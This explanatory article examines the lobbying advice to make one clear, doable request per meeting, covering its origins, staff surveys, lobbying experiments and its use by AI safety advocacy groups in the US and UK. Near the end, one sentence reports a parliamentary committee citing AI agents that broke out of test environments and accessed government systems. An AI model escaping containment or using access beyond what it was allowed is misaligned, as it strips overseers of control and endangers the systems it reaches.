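# One clear ask per meeting: a lobbying rule and its use in AI policy advocacy

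## What the rule says and where it came from

The one-ask rule is lobbying advice to end each meeting with a legislator or a legislator's aide on one clear request that the office can carry out. The request, which lobbyists call an *ask*, names a specific action, such as cosponsoring a bill (adding the legislator's name to a colleague's bill as a public sign of support). Charities, trade associations and professional lobbyists in the United States teach versions of the rule to the people they bring to Congress and state capitols. Groups that work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) have also adopted it.

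The meetings are short, mostly between 15 and 30 minutes. The American Historical Association's *Congressional Meetings 101* (2026) includes a phone script for requesting 15 minutes, which visitors should expect to spend with a staffer (a legislator's aide), perhaps in a hallway. The National Association of Realtors' *Dos and Don'ts of Meeting with Members of Congress* tells readers to be glad of 15 to 20. The *Connect Resource Manual* (2012), written by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health philanthropy, prepares grantees for anything from five minutes in a hallway to 45 around a conference table. The staffer usually covers many subjects and may know little about the visitors' subject.

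The rule has three parts: every meeting should have an ask, there should be only one, and it should be concrete and within the office's own power. Lobbying trainers broadly agree that a meeting needs an ask. The American Historical Association calls a meeting without one "a missed opportunity", and the Consumer Federation of America's *Tips for Lobbying* warns that staffers find such meetings a waste of time. Trainers also broadly agree that the ask should be something the office can do, but they disagree about how many asks a meeting should have.

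### Five versions of one request

Suppose that a constituent, someone who lives in the area the legislator represents, has come to talk about AI. The constituent could close the meeting with any of these:

1. "AI safety matters."
2. "Congress should regulate AI."
3. "Please support strong rules for AI."
4. "Will you cosponsor this bill?"
5. "Will you pass this bill?"

"AI safety matters" is a topic, and a staffer can warmly agree with it and write nothing down. "Congress should regulate AI" is a goal, but many bills would serve it, and some of them conflict with one another. "Please support strong rules" sounds like a request, but it lets the office decide what counts as strong and what counts as support, so a legislator who gives one speech and votes for a weak bill can claim to have granted it. Chris Micheli, who writes for visitors to the California legislature, says in *Effective Meetings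 with Legislators and Staff* (2019) that a vague request draws a vague response.

"Will you cosponsor this bill?" is a request for a specific action on a specific bill. A legislator can do it alone, without waiting for a vote, and anyone can check the public list of cosponsors a month later. "Will you pass this bill?" is equally clear, but no single member of Congress can pass a bill. That takes majorities in both chambers and, normally, the president's signature, so an office could say yes in good faith and then have no action to take.

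The solution is to ask for something this member can do. In *Lobbying Tips from Meredith McGehee* (2021), McGehee, a veteran Washington lobbyist who ran the political reform group Issue One at the time, advises preparing an ask before the meeting that is within the official's power and, where it matters, includes how the official should go about it. So "pass this bill" might become "please talk to the committee chair about moving this bill forward", one of the closing requests that the Consumer Federation of America suggests.

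For example, volunteers at RESULTS, an anti-poverty lobby, practise a "laser talk", a short pitch that opens with a hook, sets out a problem and a solution, and ends in "one actionable request". RESULTS's *2026 EPIC Laser Talk Worksheet* (2026) requires this request to be a yes-or-no question. The sample question is whether the member will urge appropriators (the legislators who write spending bills) to renew all current housing vouchers, a form of rent assistance, and add 250,000 new ones in fiscal year 2027. A member who is not on the spending committee cannot add vouchers directly but can urge those who are on it to do so. The question contains two demands, so even careful trainers apply "one" somewhat loosely.

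A clear, doable ask can still be wrong for the office. A legislator who has already cosponsored the bill needs a different request, and Micheli lists several: introduce a bill, vote for or against one, talk with another legislator, or get information from a regulatory agency. The right ask can also depend on party. RESULTS's *National Webinar Slides* (2025) record that during the budget fight of September 2025, volunteers took the same general message to every office, to oppose new cuts to anti-poverty programmes, but asked only Democrats to cosponsor a specific food security bill.

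### The reasons behind it

The American Historical Association sets aside one or two minutes of a fifteen-minute meeting for a personal story, and McGehee tells visitors to speak for ten minutes at most, hopefully less. A realtor who raised five issues, the most that the National Association of Realtors recommends, would have three minutes for each, including introductions and the staffer's questions. That is hardly enough time to do more than mention each issue.

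The staffer then has to relay the request to the legislator, who was not in the meeting. According to the National Association of Realtors, staffers in many offices write the legislator a summary memo, which has great influence. A request that fits into one sentence has a fair chance of reaching the legislator intact. If the visitors make five requests, the staffer chooses which to put first and which to leave out, and the visitors have no say.

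Congressional offices also divide their work by subject. The American Institute of Physics's *Communicating With Congress* (1995) says that a letter covering many topics has to go to several aides, which delays the reply. Visitors likewise book meetings with the legislative assistant who handles their issue, so someone who brings up a second subject may well be telling it to the wrong person. Applying the point about letters to meetings is an inference, though it seems a safe one.

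A yes-or-no question also makes follow-up easier, because visitors can write down the answer, even if it is "we'll look at it". Volunteers who use the American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network's *Hook, Line, and Sinker* ask the question, wait for the response and enter it on a report-back form. The Consumer Federation of America has one group member ask the question and another take notes. Its thank-you note then lists whatever the office promised, and the group later checks whether the legislator did it. A group can't follow up this way on a general statement such as "AI safety matters", because it doesn't ask the legislator to do anything the group could check.

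All of these reasons favour a short list over a long one, but nearly all of them would also allow two related requests on the same subject. Micheli argues for stopping at one. He warns that a visitor who makes several requests may get only the easiest or least controversial and lose the one that mattered. Once the office has agreed to something, it can feel that it has done its part. The argument is persuasive if the visitor cares mainly about the hard request. If the small one is worth having in its own right, getting it looks like a modest success, since the visitor might have left with nothing by asking only for the hard one.

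Practitioners give these reasons from experience and offer no measurements, even for the warning about wasted time.

### One request, or a few

Deanna Gelak gives a strict version of the rule in her handbook *Lobbying and Advocacy*, where she tells visitors to Congress to select one issue, stick to it and advocate no more than one point in a single meeting. Micheli's wording is closer to the modern slogan: "Try not to make more than one request per meeting." But he advises ranking the requests if there must be several.

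Other trainers are less strict. McGehee allows up to three topics. The National Association of Realtors recommends a list of three to five issues but warns on the same sheet against bringing too many. The cancer advocates write "ask/s" without setting a limit. The Consumer Federation of America speaks of asks in the plural but forbids visitors to raise separate issues just because time is left over. The slogan blurs this difference between keeping to one subject and making one request. A group can keep to one subject and still make two requests about it, such as to cosponsor a bill and to speak to the committee chair. Most of the manuals emphasize the single subject more than the single request.

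Citizens' Climate Lobby, whose volunteers press Congress for climate legislation, teaches this rule in its training. Each meeting has an Asker, and Squire's *Practice effective climate lobbying with a meeting demonstration* describes a training session in which volunteers were to keep one bill, the Energy Innovation Act, as the clear focus. The session's host, Brett Cease, said the worst outcome "is you leave and they have no idea why they are ..." Yet the group's *Preparing For Lobby Days* includes a course on "Primary & Secondary Asks", and the names imply that one request matters more than the other. This still serves most of the one-ask rule's purpose, since the staffer knows what the visitors want most. But it raises Micheli's worry, because an office that dislikes the primary ask now has something easier to grant.

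The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation loosens the rule in a different way, by treating the ask as the start of a relationship. It defines an ask as "a specific request that you make of your policymaker", and says a good one is within the policymaker's power, tied to the policymaker's interests and useful to the visitor's work. Its favourite example is an invitation to see a project at first hand. Others are a letter of introduction to a community leader, or a statement in the *Congressional Record*, the published daily account of proceedings in Congress. The foundation recommends the statement partly because a staffer has to learn about the group in order to edit it. One grantee, who ran a programme in Seattle, recalled that the office asked "What do you want from us?" before her group could get to its request, which was an easy one, for the senator to speak at a graduation.

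The Animal Welfare Institute's *Why Advocate?* separates policy asks, which concern legislation or other government action, from relationship-building asks, such as an invitation to an event. The one-ask rule fits both, but success means something different in each case. A legislator who declines to support a bill has refused the main purpose of the meeting, while one who declines a site visit may accept the next invitation.

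### Where it came from

The advice to be specific is older than the slogan. In January 1967 Morris Udall, a congressman from Arizona, sent his constituents a newsletter on how to write to him. Udall (1967) explained in *The Right to Write* that about 20,000 bills come up in each Congress, so a writer should give the bill's number or popular title. He was much less keen on the yes-or-no question. He asked constituents not to demand a commitment before the facts were in, since a bill may run to 100 pages with 20 other provisions and rarely becomes law in its original form. He had once voted against his own "Udall Bill" after a committee changed it. A trainer today might reply that cosponsorship is a smaller promise than a vote, but Udall's objection is still a good one.

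Advice to limit a letter to one subject appears in the 1990s. AIP's *Communicating With Congress* (1994) told physicists to keep letters to one page and "usually one subject", and to request action in the last paragraph. A year later, the word "usually" was gone. For personal visits, which last around fifteen minutes, AIP recommended making a specific request and leaving a one-page summary with the office, which lobbyists now call a leave-behind. It set no separate limit on the number of requests, but referred visitors to the guidelines for letters. The rule for meetings may have developed from the rule for letters. However, this evidence comes only from surviving texts that are easy to find, and lobbyists may already have been giving the same advice orally for decades.

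The origins of the volunteer lobbies are clearer. Sam Daley-Harris founded RESULTS in 1980 and began coaching Citizens' Climate Lobby three months before its launch in 2007, according to the Aspen Institute's *A Master Class in Developing Effective Grassroots Engagement*. His involvement would explain why both groups train their volunteers so thoroughly, but it does not show that the single request goes back to 1980, because the worksheet that calls for "one actionable request" dates from 2026.

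The rule shares some ideas with the work of Saul Alinsky, the Chicago activist who shaped modern community organising and died in 1972. *Community Organizing* (Sen, 2003) attributes five premises to him, including that a campaign should focus on a specific, individual decision maker and that it should aim at immediate, concrete changes. In *Rules for Radicals*, Alinsky defined an issue as "something you can do something about" (quoted in Bowdoin College's *Principles of Organizing*). Organisers in his tradition sometimes speak of "stop sign organizing", after the demand that a city put up a stop sign at a dangerous junction (YES! Magazine, *Why Saul Alinsky, Author of "Rules" for Social Change, Would Probably Break Them Today*). A stop sign is close to an ideal ask because it is small, visible and within the power of a city official.

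But Alinsky is not an authority for making only one ask. Podur's *Review of "The Activist's Handbook" and "Rules for Radicals"* notes that he thought an organisation needs many issues as a person needs oxygen. His successors studied past failed drives and concluded that single-issue groups died when their issue lost its force. That conclusion is about how organisations survive, and a group with ten issues can still take one of them to each meeting. None of the lobbying guides above credits him.

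The noun "ask" probably came to lobbying from fundraising. *It's a big ask* (Grammarphobia, 2014), citing the *Oxford English Dictionary*, dates the noun to Old English and the modern phrase "big ask" to Australia in 1987. On the American Dialect Society's mailing list in 2012, Dan Goncharoff explained that charities call an invitation to donate money a request, but an invitation to donate $100 an "ask". West (2012) replied in *another head-scratcher* that grassroots lobbyists use the same noun for whatever they want the legislator to do, and that "to make the ask" is the moment the rest of the conversation has been leading up to. Goncharoff (2014), in *ask, n*, traced the fundraising use back to at least 1990. The fundraiser's $100, the lobbyist's bill number and the salesperson's closing question serve the same purpose, though no document links the lobbying rule to sales training.

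No one has a good claim to have invented the rule. Several professions that depend on asking busy people for things seem to have arrived at much the same advice.

### When an ask becomes lobbying

US tax law limits the concrete asks that charities can make of legislators. It treats a message to a legislator as lobbying, roughly, when the message refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. General education about a problem does not count. Public charities may lobby as long as it does not become a substantial part of what they do. Private foundations face a much stricter rule, and one of them, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, permits no lobbying on the visits it pays for. Its grantees may mention that they receive federal money, but they may not ask Congress to continue it. If a staffer brings up a pending bill, the grantees explain the restriction and go back to describing their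 work.

Of the five versions above, "AI safety matters" is therefore the legally safest for a charity and the least useful to a staffer, while "Will you cosponsor this bill?" is plainly lobbying. A charity whose one ask is about legislation has to count the meeting against its lobbying limit. A group on a foundation-sponsored visit can still follow the rule, but it has to ask for something else, such as a site visit or a letter of introduction.

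## What staff surveys and lobbying experiments show

Surveys of congressional staff support part of the one-ask rule. Most staffers say a specific request helps them, and most say visitors often bring too many topics. Field experiments, in which researchers randomly choose which legislators an advocate will contact, show that a request from constituents can change votes. But none of these experiments compared one request with several, or a clear request with a vague one, so they don't test the rule.

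### What staffers say they want

Most of the survey evidence comes from the Congressional Management Foundation (CMF), a nonpartisan nonprofit that trains congressional offices and also the advocates who visit them. In 2015 CMF surveyed 233 House and Senate aides, from legislative assistants to chiefs of staff. It asked how helpful four elements of a constituent's message were, and how frequently messages contained them. Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper (2017), in *Citizen-Centric Advocacy*, report these answers:

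| Element of the message | Helpful or very helpful | Frequent or very frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Impact of the bill on the district or state | 91% | 9% |
| Reasons for supporting or opposing the bill | 90% | 50% |
| Specific request, or ask | 88% | 59% |
| Personal story | 79% | 18% |

Staffers value the ask, but they already see it more often than anything else on the list. They rarely see information about local impact. A constituent who can improve only one thing in a letter would probably do better to add the number of local patients or jobs at stake than to sharpen the request.

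Those figures are about written messages. For meetings, the best source is *How to Hug a Porcupine*, a set of CMF training slides. It reports how many staffers said constituents very or somewhat frequently made unspecific requests (81%) or raised too many topics or talking points (84%). The slides give no date or sample size for this question. Staffers also complained about nearly everything else on the list, including groups with too many participants (85%) and visitors with no data on impact (90%), and only rudeness, at 23%, fell below half.

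Most messages contain an ask, but many visitors fail to make a clear one. This may be because campaign organisers write the request into a form email, while a visitor has to say it aloud to a stranger.

Staffers also want to know the ask early. In 2014 CMF asked legislative directors and legislative assistants how helpful they found seven things a group might send before a meeting. A specific request for action ranked first, with 79% calling it very helpful, one point ahead of facts about the impact on the district. Staffers sometimes write the legislator a memo before the meeting, and they can't include a request that visitors save for the end. Visitors can still end on the ask, as the rule advises, as long as the office has already seen it.

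CMF has less evidence on how many requests to make. The closest item is the complaint about too many topics, which doesn't measure the number of requests. Fitch and colleagues mention, without criticism, that constituents on an organised lobby day usually discuss two or three issues. Staffers like short documents, but a one-page document can easily hold three requests. According to CMF's *Face-to-Face with Congress*, 94% of House chiefs of staff found a one- or two-page leave-behind helpful, compared with 18% for one of five pages or more.

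### Relationships and training

CMF's main advice to advocacy groups is to build relationships. Fitch and colleagues contrast this with "transactional communications", such as mass form emails, and suggest that groups track how often their members meet legislators and whether a key legislator has visited them.

One of their examples is a food bank manager who, before a budget vote in 2015, asked her Twitter followers to contact their representative. A staffer phoned her, annoyed at the pressure, and several conversations followed. Some months later, before another budget vote, the office contacted her first. Her blunt public ask had started the relationship. This is one success story, chosen by an organisation that teaches the method, but it suggests that asks and relationships can work together.

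CMF also tried out its advice with Feeding America, a network of food banks. In 2015 and 2016 it gave 44 food bank representatives a course in advocacy, with more than 40 hours of training in the first year, and then surveyed the staffers they met. Of about 60 staffers, 92% said the visitors were specific in their request, and 97% called them very prepared, which only 12% of staffers say of a typical constituent. The training seems to have gotten the visitors to follow CMF's advice. But CMF had no comparison group of untrained food bank representatives, and it measured what staffers thought of the visitors, not what the legislators did afterward.

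### What staffers' answers leave open

A clear ask can help a staffer without being effective for the advocate. It is easier to write down and pass on, but also easier to refuse, and a staffer with a full day of meetings may be grateful for a request they can plainly turn down.

Staffers also have reasons to flatter constituents. In the 2015 survey, 94% said that a constituent's visit would have some or a lot of influence on an undecided legislator. On the CMF slides, 54% said such a visit would have a lot of influence, compared with 7% for a lobbyist's visit. *Writing your representatives*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people who work for elected officials would be expected to say this. Lobbyists, who have their own reasons to say so, had told the essay's author that policymakers pay more attention to lobbyists.

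It is also unclear how typical the respondents are. For an earlier survey in 2010, CMF emailed every House chief of staff and legislative director, along with Senate administrative directors and some staff associations. CMF's *Perceptions of Citizen Advocacy on Capitol Hill* (2011) reports 260 respondents, with a party balance close to that of Congress. By its figures, about 94 of the roughly 870 House chiefs of staff and legislative directors responded, or about one in nine. Staffers who care about constituent mail were presumably more likely to reply.

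The surveys still have some value, because staffers know best what makes their own work easier and have no obvious reason to exaggerate how much they like a specific request. But finding out what changes a legislator's behaviour requires a different method.

### When constituents make the request

Bergan and Cole (2014), in *Call Your Legislator*, report an experiment from a 2011 campaign in Michigan for Matt's Safe School Law, a bill to make every public school district adopt an anti-bullying policy. They randomly assigned the state's 148 legislators to receive no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator. If they agreed, the firm told them to give their name and urge the legislator to support the current anti-bullying bill. On the final vote, support was about 12 percentage points higher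 among the legislators assigned to receive calls.

The number of calls had no detectable effect. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that a few calls are enough. He also notes that bullying was a low-profile issue on which the parties had not taken clear sides, and he expects smaller effects on more polarised issues.

Bergan had found an even larger effect in New Hampshire, where constituents emailed legislators in support of smoke-free workplace bills. The emails raised support on critical votes by an estimated 20 points (Bergan, 2023, *Ask the expert*). Each legislator received an average of about three. Members of Congress were already getting 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week by 2013 (figures cited in *Writing your representatives*), so three more would hardly be noticed there.

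The Michigan callers followed the one-ask rule very closely. They named a bill and asked for one action, which the legislator could take alone. But all the callers had the same instruction, and legislators in the control group got no calls, so the 12-point effect combines the effect of the call with that of the ask. Callers who said only that bullying worried them might have done just as well.

### When lobbyists make it

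The results for lobbyists are more mixed. In *Social Lobbying*, Grose, Lopez and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment they ran with a lobbying firm in the California legislature. The firm invited a random third of legislators to meet in their offices and another third to meet in a restaurant, and did not invite the rest. In both settings, the lobbyist asked the legislator or staffer to support a state policy and say so on social media.

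*When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, published by Good Authority, reports that legislators in the restaurant group backed the policy over 25 percentage points more often than those in either of the other groups. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) cites the effect as 12 points. The figures may differ because one counts every legislator the firm invited and the other counts only those who came.

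The office meetings are the more interesting result for the one-ask rule. Legislators there heard a specific request that they could grant in a few minutes, but it seems to have done little better than no contact at all, while the same wording worked much better over dinner.

Between 2016 and 2018, Camp and colleagues ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures to test whether a lobbyist's policy expertise wins public support for a bill. They found no sign that it does in any of the four.

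The first experiment took place in the lower house of a southern state. A citizen advocate, a disabled veteran, briefed legislators face to face on bills for veterans, while a legislative staffer gave the same information to other legislators. Each briefing covered four bills, drawn at random from 16. Legislators cosponsored a bill 16.3% of the time when they got no briefing on it, 13.5% after a briefing from the advocate, and 26.7% after one from the staffer.

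Two popular bills happened to come up unusually often in the staffer's briefings, which inflated that result. After Camp and colleagues adjusted for this, the staffer's effect fell to 4 percentage points with a standard error of 3.1, so the true effect could easily be zero. They still conclude that legislators trust a nonpartisan staffer more than an outside advocate.

Stronger evidence comes from the year before, when the same staffer briefed legislators in the same chamber. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, found that these briefings raised cosponsorship by 60% over the usual rate, or about 5 percentage points. When the staffer explained a drafting flaw in one bill, legislators became less likely to cosponsor it or vote for it. Zelizer describes the briefings as nonpartisan, technical research, so the results suggest that information from a trusted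 source can influence legislators without a campaigner's ask.

The other three experiments by Camp and colleagues provide more evidence about asks. In a northern state, a private college's lobbyist emailed just over 200 legislators and asked them to tweet their support for two education programmes in the state budget. A random selection also got a page of research on one of the programmes. Only 1.4% tweeted in support of a programme after getting the research on it, against 2.9% without it. In a repeat the following year, the figures were 2.4% and 3.4%. The differences are too small to mean much, but very few legislators tweeted in either year, even though tweeting is free and entirely within their power.

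In the last experiment, the president of a trade association emailed 96 legislators asking them to tweet about student aid with a specific hashtag, and did not contact another 100. Nobody in either group tweeted about it.

An email is much easier to ignore than a visitor, and dozens of colleges were lobbying on student aid at about the same time. Most of the legislators also heard from these lobbyists only once or twice, whereas lobbyists generally say their influence comes from years of acquaintance. These results show that an ask can be specific and easy to grant and still achieve nothing, but they don't show that asks fail in meetings.

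### Why allies might respond and opponents might not

In two of these studies, advocates did best with legislators who were already sympathetic. The restaurant meetings were least effective with legislators whose politics were far from the interest group's. Zelizer's briefings persuaded legislators who were predisposed to support the bills, but not those who were unlikely to.

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) offers a theory that would explain this. Hall and Deardorff set out to explain why lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if the aim is to change minds. They argue that the aim is usually to help these legislators. A legislator cares about many issues and has too few staff to pursue them all, so a lobbyist who brings research, draft text or a count of likely votes allows the office to do more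 on an issue they both care about.

In Hall and Deardorff's model, an office divides any time a lobbyist saves it in the same proportions as the rest of its time. If an office spends two of its ten spare hours on the lobbyist's issue, and the lobbyist saves it five hours by writing a speech the legislator was going to give anyway, only one of those five hours goes to the issue. A stronger ally, who already spends six hours in ten on the issue, would give it three.

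Hall and Deardorff think that most lobbying is closer to a matching grant, in which the help grows with the office's own effort. If the lobbyist adds an hour for every hour the office spends, an office that spends two hours gets four hours' worth of work and has a reason to spend more. An opponent spends no time on the cause, so the lobbyist has nothing to match. They therefore predict that lobbying will increase the efforts of allies, especially strong ones, but not those of opponents or the uncommitted.

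This theory is about helping offices, so applying it to requests is an inference, though the two are closely related. A doable ask, such as "will you offer this amendment, which we have drafted?", saves work for an office that wants the result. Making the request easier doesn't sway an office that opposes the amendment, because lack of time isn't why it would refuse.

The theory gives less support to the easiest asks, such as cosponsoring a bill or posting a tweet, because they take so little effort that a lobbyist has hardly anything to subsidise. On this view, an advocate should save more demanding requests for committed allies and bring the materials needed to carry them out. Requests compete for the same staff hours, which favours a short list, but a strong ally might welcome a second request.

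The Michigan phone calls don't fit this pattern, since Bergan and Cole found no reliable difference in the calls' effect by party or ideology. That may be because the callers were telling legislators what voters wanted rather than offering help, and learning what voters want can change a legislator's own position. Hall and Deardorff accept that some lobbying works this way, though they think it is relatively uncommon.

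### The missing comparison

Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, reviews nine experiments on grassroots lobbying and on access to officials, none of which compares one request with several. The researchers varied such things as whether constituents made contact at all, whether people asking for a meeting were campaign donors, and whether an email came from someone with a typically white or typically Black name. In a later survey experiment, Bergan and two co-authors showed local officials a hypothetical email about the minimum wage and varied the evidence in it, but not the request. Officials were more likely to think that the writer understood the issue if the email cited a study.

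The nearest test on elected officials comes from outside lobbying. Todd Rogers and Jessica Lasky-Fink emailed 7,002 U.S. school board members asking them to fill in a short survey. Some received a 127-word email and the others a 49-word one, both ending with the same single request. *When Writing for Busy Readers, Less Is More*, published in Behavioral Scientist, reports that 2.7% responded to the long version and 4.8% to the short one. Rogers and Lasky-Fink suspect that some recipients of the long email never reached the request. This supports the idea behind the rule, that extra material can make people miss an ask. But the experiment varied the number of words, not the number of requests, and a staffer can't skim a meeting the way a reader can skim an email.

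A simple experiment could test the rule directly. An advocate would brief some randomly chosen legislators on one priority bill and others on that bill and three more, and end every meeting by asking them to cosponsor whatever they had discussed. Researchers would count cosponsors for the priority bill and for all four bills together. If the one-bill meetings won more support for the priority bill, that would be evidence for the rule. If the four-bill meetings did just as well on that bill and also won cosponsors for the others, Micheli's warning that offices grant the easy request and drop the important one would look mistaken. The test would need many more meetings than the 22 the veterans' advocate held, so the large volunteer lobbies, which already send hundreds of people to Congress on a single day, are most likely to run it.

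## How AI safety groups have used the rule

AI safety groups have not published an experiment of that kind, but several have counted their meetings and written about what they asked for. Their requests have become more specific over time. In 2023 one advocate held meetings in Congress without an ask. In September 2026 a British group got a member of Parliament (MP) to introduce a bill it had drafted.

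### Meetings without an ask

In May and June 2023, an advocate who writes under the name Orpheus had about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers about the risks of AI. He was working for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, though the trip was his own idea. He describes the trip in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (Orpheus and hath), a dialogue on the forum LessWrong. He wanted to make staffers aware of the risks, learn what their offices thought and planned, and try out ideas for regulation he was preparing for a federal agency.

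The staffers were friendlier than he had expected. Most knew little about AI and were glad to have someone explain what a large language model is. Many took the risk of human extinction seriously, but he had given them nothing to do about it, and they told him, in effect, that they were pleased somebody else was working on it.

Orpheus described a licensing system for advanced AI to staffers, who wanted to see a short version written like a bill. "Lots of people asked me if I had draft legislation," he recalls. He didn't, and says he would bring a short draft if he did the meetings again. He would also carry a one-page summary from the start, which he began doing only halfway through.

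Yet he credits most of the trip's impact to finding out which staffers were allies and getting to know them. He counted about four who cared a lot about extinction risk and could help move a bill. This is consistent with his regret, because those four could have used a draft. If, as Hall and Deardorff theorize, lobbying mainly helps allies do more, a finished text would have helped those four most and the other offices very little.

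Orpheus had also helped write a public statement for CAIS, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Scientists and the heads of leading AI companies signed it that spring. He now thinks his work on it had more than 100 times the impact of many other things he has done. Another group later opened its ask with the statement.

### The rule enters the guides

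AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams try out AI safety projects, supported a project on whether constituents can influence policy by contacting their legislators. After ten conversations with current and former congressional staff, the team advised constituents to stay on topic and ideally make only one request, about a current bill identified by number. It warned that multiple asks, like length or a hostile tone, make a message harder for a junior staffer to summarise for the legislator. The general lobbying manuals give the same reasoning, and the team had no measurements of its own.

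PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems, wrote its *US Lobbying Guide* for Americans who have never lobbied. The guide divides a 30-minute meeting into five minutes of introductions, ten on the problem, five on the ask and ten on questions about the legislator's own views. The sample ask is whether the representative will cosponsor a named bill. The guide warns volunteers that the staffer probably can't answer on the spot and advises them to repeat the request in a thank-you email and again two weeks later.

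If there is no bill to support, PauseAI suggests asking the member to make AI safety a priority and talk to colleagues about it. These are weak substitutes, because nobody outside the office could tell whether the member had talked to colleagues, and "make AI safety a priority" is hardly more of a request than "AI safety matters". A volunteer without a bill would do better to ask the member to raise a question at a hearing.

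PauseAI's advice for other countries, *Tips for effective lobbying*, does not set aside a place for an ask. It tells advocates to be clear about the urgency, the risk and the solution, which is a pause on AI training and a global treaty. No single legislator can deliver either. The only request it suggests that a legislator could grant alone is an introduction to other people who might be interested.

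### Four meetings a year

The Center for AI Policy, which launched in June 2023 to press Congress for AI safety laws, had a draft bill, which Orpheus lacked. It published the model bill, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2024 and rewrote it a year later to appeal more to Republicans. Jason Green-Lowe, its executive director, reported 406 congressional meetings in under two years. The group met most of the House and Senate staffers responsible for AI policy for 30 minutes about once a quarter. At that rate, an advocate who makes one ask per meeting can still make about four a year to each office.

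A request to support the model bill would count as one ask, but the bill combines compulsory safety audits, a government office that could block a new AI system, liability rules, reporting by sellers of AI chips and emergency powers. Congress did not take it up. The group had more success when it helped offices with bills they were already writing. Three offices accepted its edits, such as giving a safety office more power, but none of those bills passed, which Green-Lowe blames on an unusually unproductive Congress. The group also endorsed about a dozen bills, and was the only organisation listed as endorsing one that would have spent $5 million helping laboratories check who buys synthetic DNA.

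Green-Lowe gave these figures in a fundraising appeal, where he warned that the group would have to close within 30 days without new donors. He therefore had a strong reason to present the meetings favorably. Outsiders can't check the edits because he declined to name the three offices, which would breach Washington etiquette.

### ControlAI's campaign statement

ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), has used a single ask more systematically than the others. Its advisers brief British politicians and then ask them to support a short campaign statement, which is published with its supporters' names. The statement opens with the CAIS warning about extinction and praises specialised AI for science and medicine. It then warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and calls on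 the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

Like cosponsoring a bill, supporting ControlAI's campaign statement is something a politician can do alone and anyone can check, because ControlAI puts supporters' names and faces on its website. But "binding regulation" could mean many different laws, and a supporter could later vote for a weak one without breaking any promise. Asking for a specific action while leaving the law open probably made it easier for ControlAI to win supporters from every major party. Its *Campaign Statement* page also invited lawmakers who wanted to go further to introduce a complete draft bill.

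In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez reports that she briefed over 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She writes that one in three agreed to support the campaign "when presented with a clear ask".

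Lobbying manuals tend to overlook a reason she gives for making an ask. Parliamentarians are polite and rarely tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time, so asking them for a public signature gets a more honest answer than asking whether they found the briefing useful.

García Martínez also tries to end each meeting by asking whether a colleague might be interested, and requests an introduction if she has trouble reaching that person. This is strictly a second ask, but Micheli's warning about easy requests seems to apply less here because an introduction takes a minute and doesn't compete with the signature. A politician who won't sign may also know someone who will.

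The introductions seem to have helped. García Martínez later wrote in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get. Recruitment then grew steadily until the list reached 40 or 50, when supporters began introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange. By February 2026 she had given 140 first briefings, and over 100 parliamentarians supported the statement, although staffers and MPs had told ControlAI at the start that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

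Only 14 of the 140 briefings were with staffers alone, so García Martínez could usually put her request to the politician directly.

One of these politicians interrupted García Martínez to ask what to do about the problem she was explaining, adding, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." She thought this was a fair complaint. A lawmaker used to problems like a poor local bus service has no obvious way to act on superintelligence. García Martínez now mentions possible next steps much earlier in the conversation. The surveys of congressional staff also support making the ask early.

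### How to read ControlAI's numbers

*ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) and *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, later extended the count.

| Date | Briefings or meetings in the UK | UK supporters | Share who signed after a briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | over 70 parliamentarians | not given | about 1 in 3 |
| February 2026 | 140 first briefings | over 100 | not given |
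| March 2026 | not given | over 110 | about 1 in 2 |
| 5 May 2026 | over 160 meetings | 125 | 48.5% |

The share who signed rose from a third to about a half while the request stayed much the same, so something other than the clarity of the ask must have caused the rise. The advisers had more practice, new recruits could see colleagues' names on the list, and AI was in the news more. García Martínez mentions sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development as outside reasons for lawmakers' interest. Later events gave them more reasons. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, cites AI agents that broke out of test environments and accessed government systems.

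ControlAI also had no comparison group of politicians who got the same briefing with a vaguer request or with three requests. The success rate of one in two could therefore be due to the ask, the briefing, or the kind of politician who accepts a meeting about AI.

Not all the signatures came from briefings. A rate of 48.5% across 160 meetings would give about 78 signatures, so perhaps 45 or more of the 125 supporters signed by email or before their meeting began. Mass emails from the public account for few of these. ControlAI's British subscribers sent over 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates won five to ten supporters, at best one per thousand emails.

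The groups are reporting on their own work. Two members of Torchbearer Community, a volunteer network that some ControlAI staff founded, wrote the assessment, and ControlAI commented on a draft. The assessment discloses these ties. The number of supporters is still fairly trustworthy because the names are public, and a politician listed by mistake would presumably object. The success rate is harder to check because only ControlAI knows who said no.

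The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds it among the fastest, recruiting about 94 parliamentarians a year. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, recruited about 45 a year. ControlAI's rate assumes a start in December 2024. Counting from September 2024, when García Martínez says the briefings began, would lower it to about 75. That would still be faster than Zero Hour, but slower than the People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on the European Union that signed up 87 MPs in a year.

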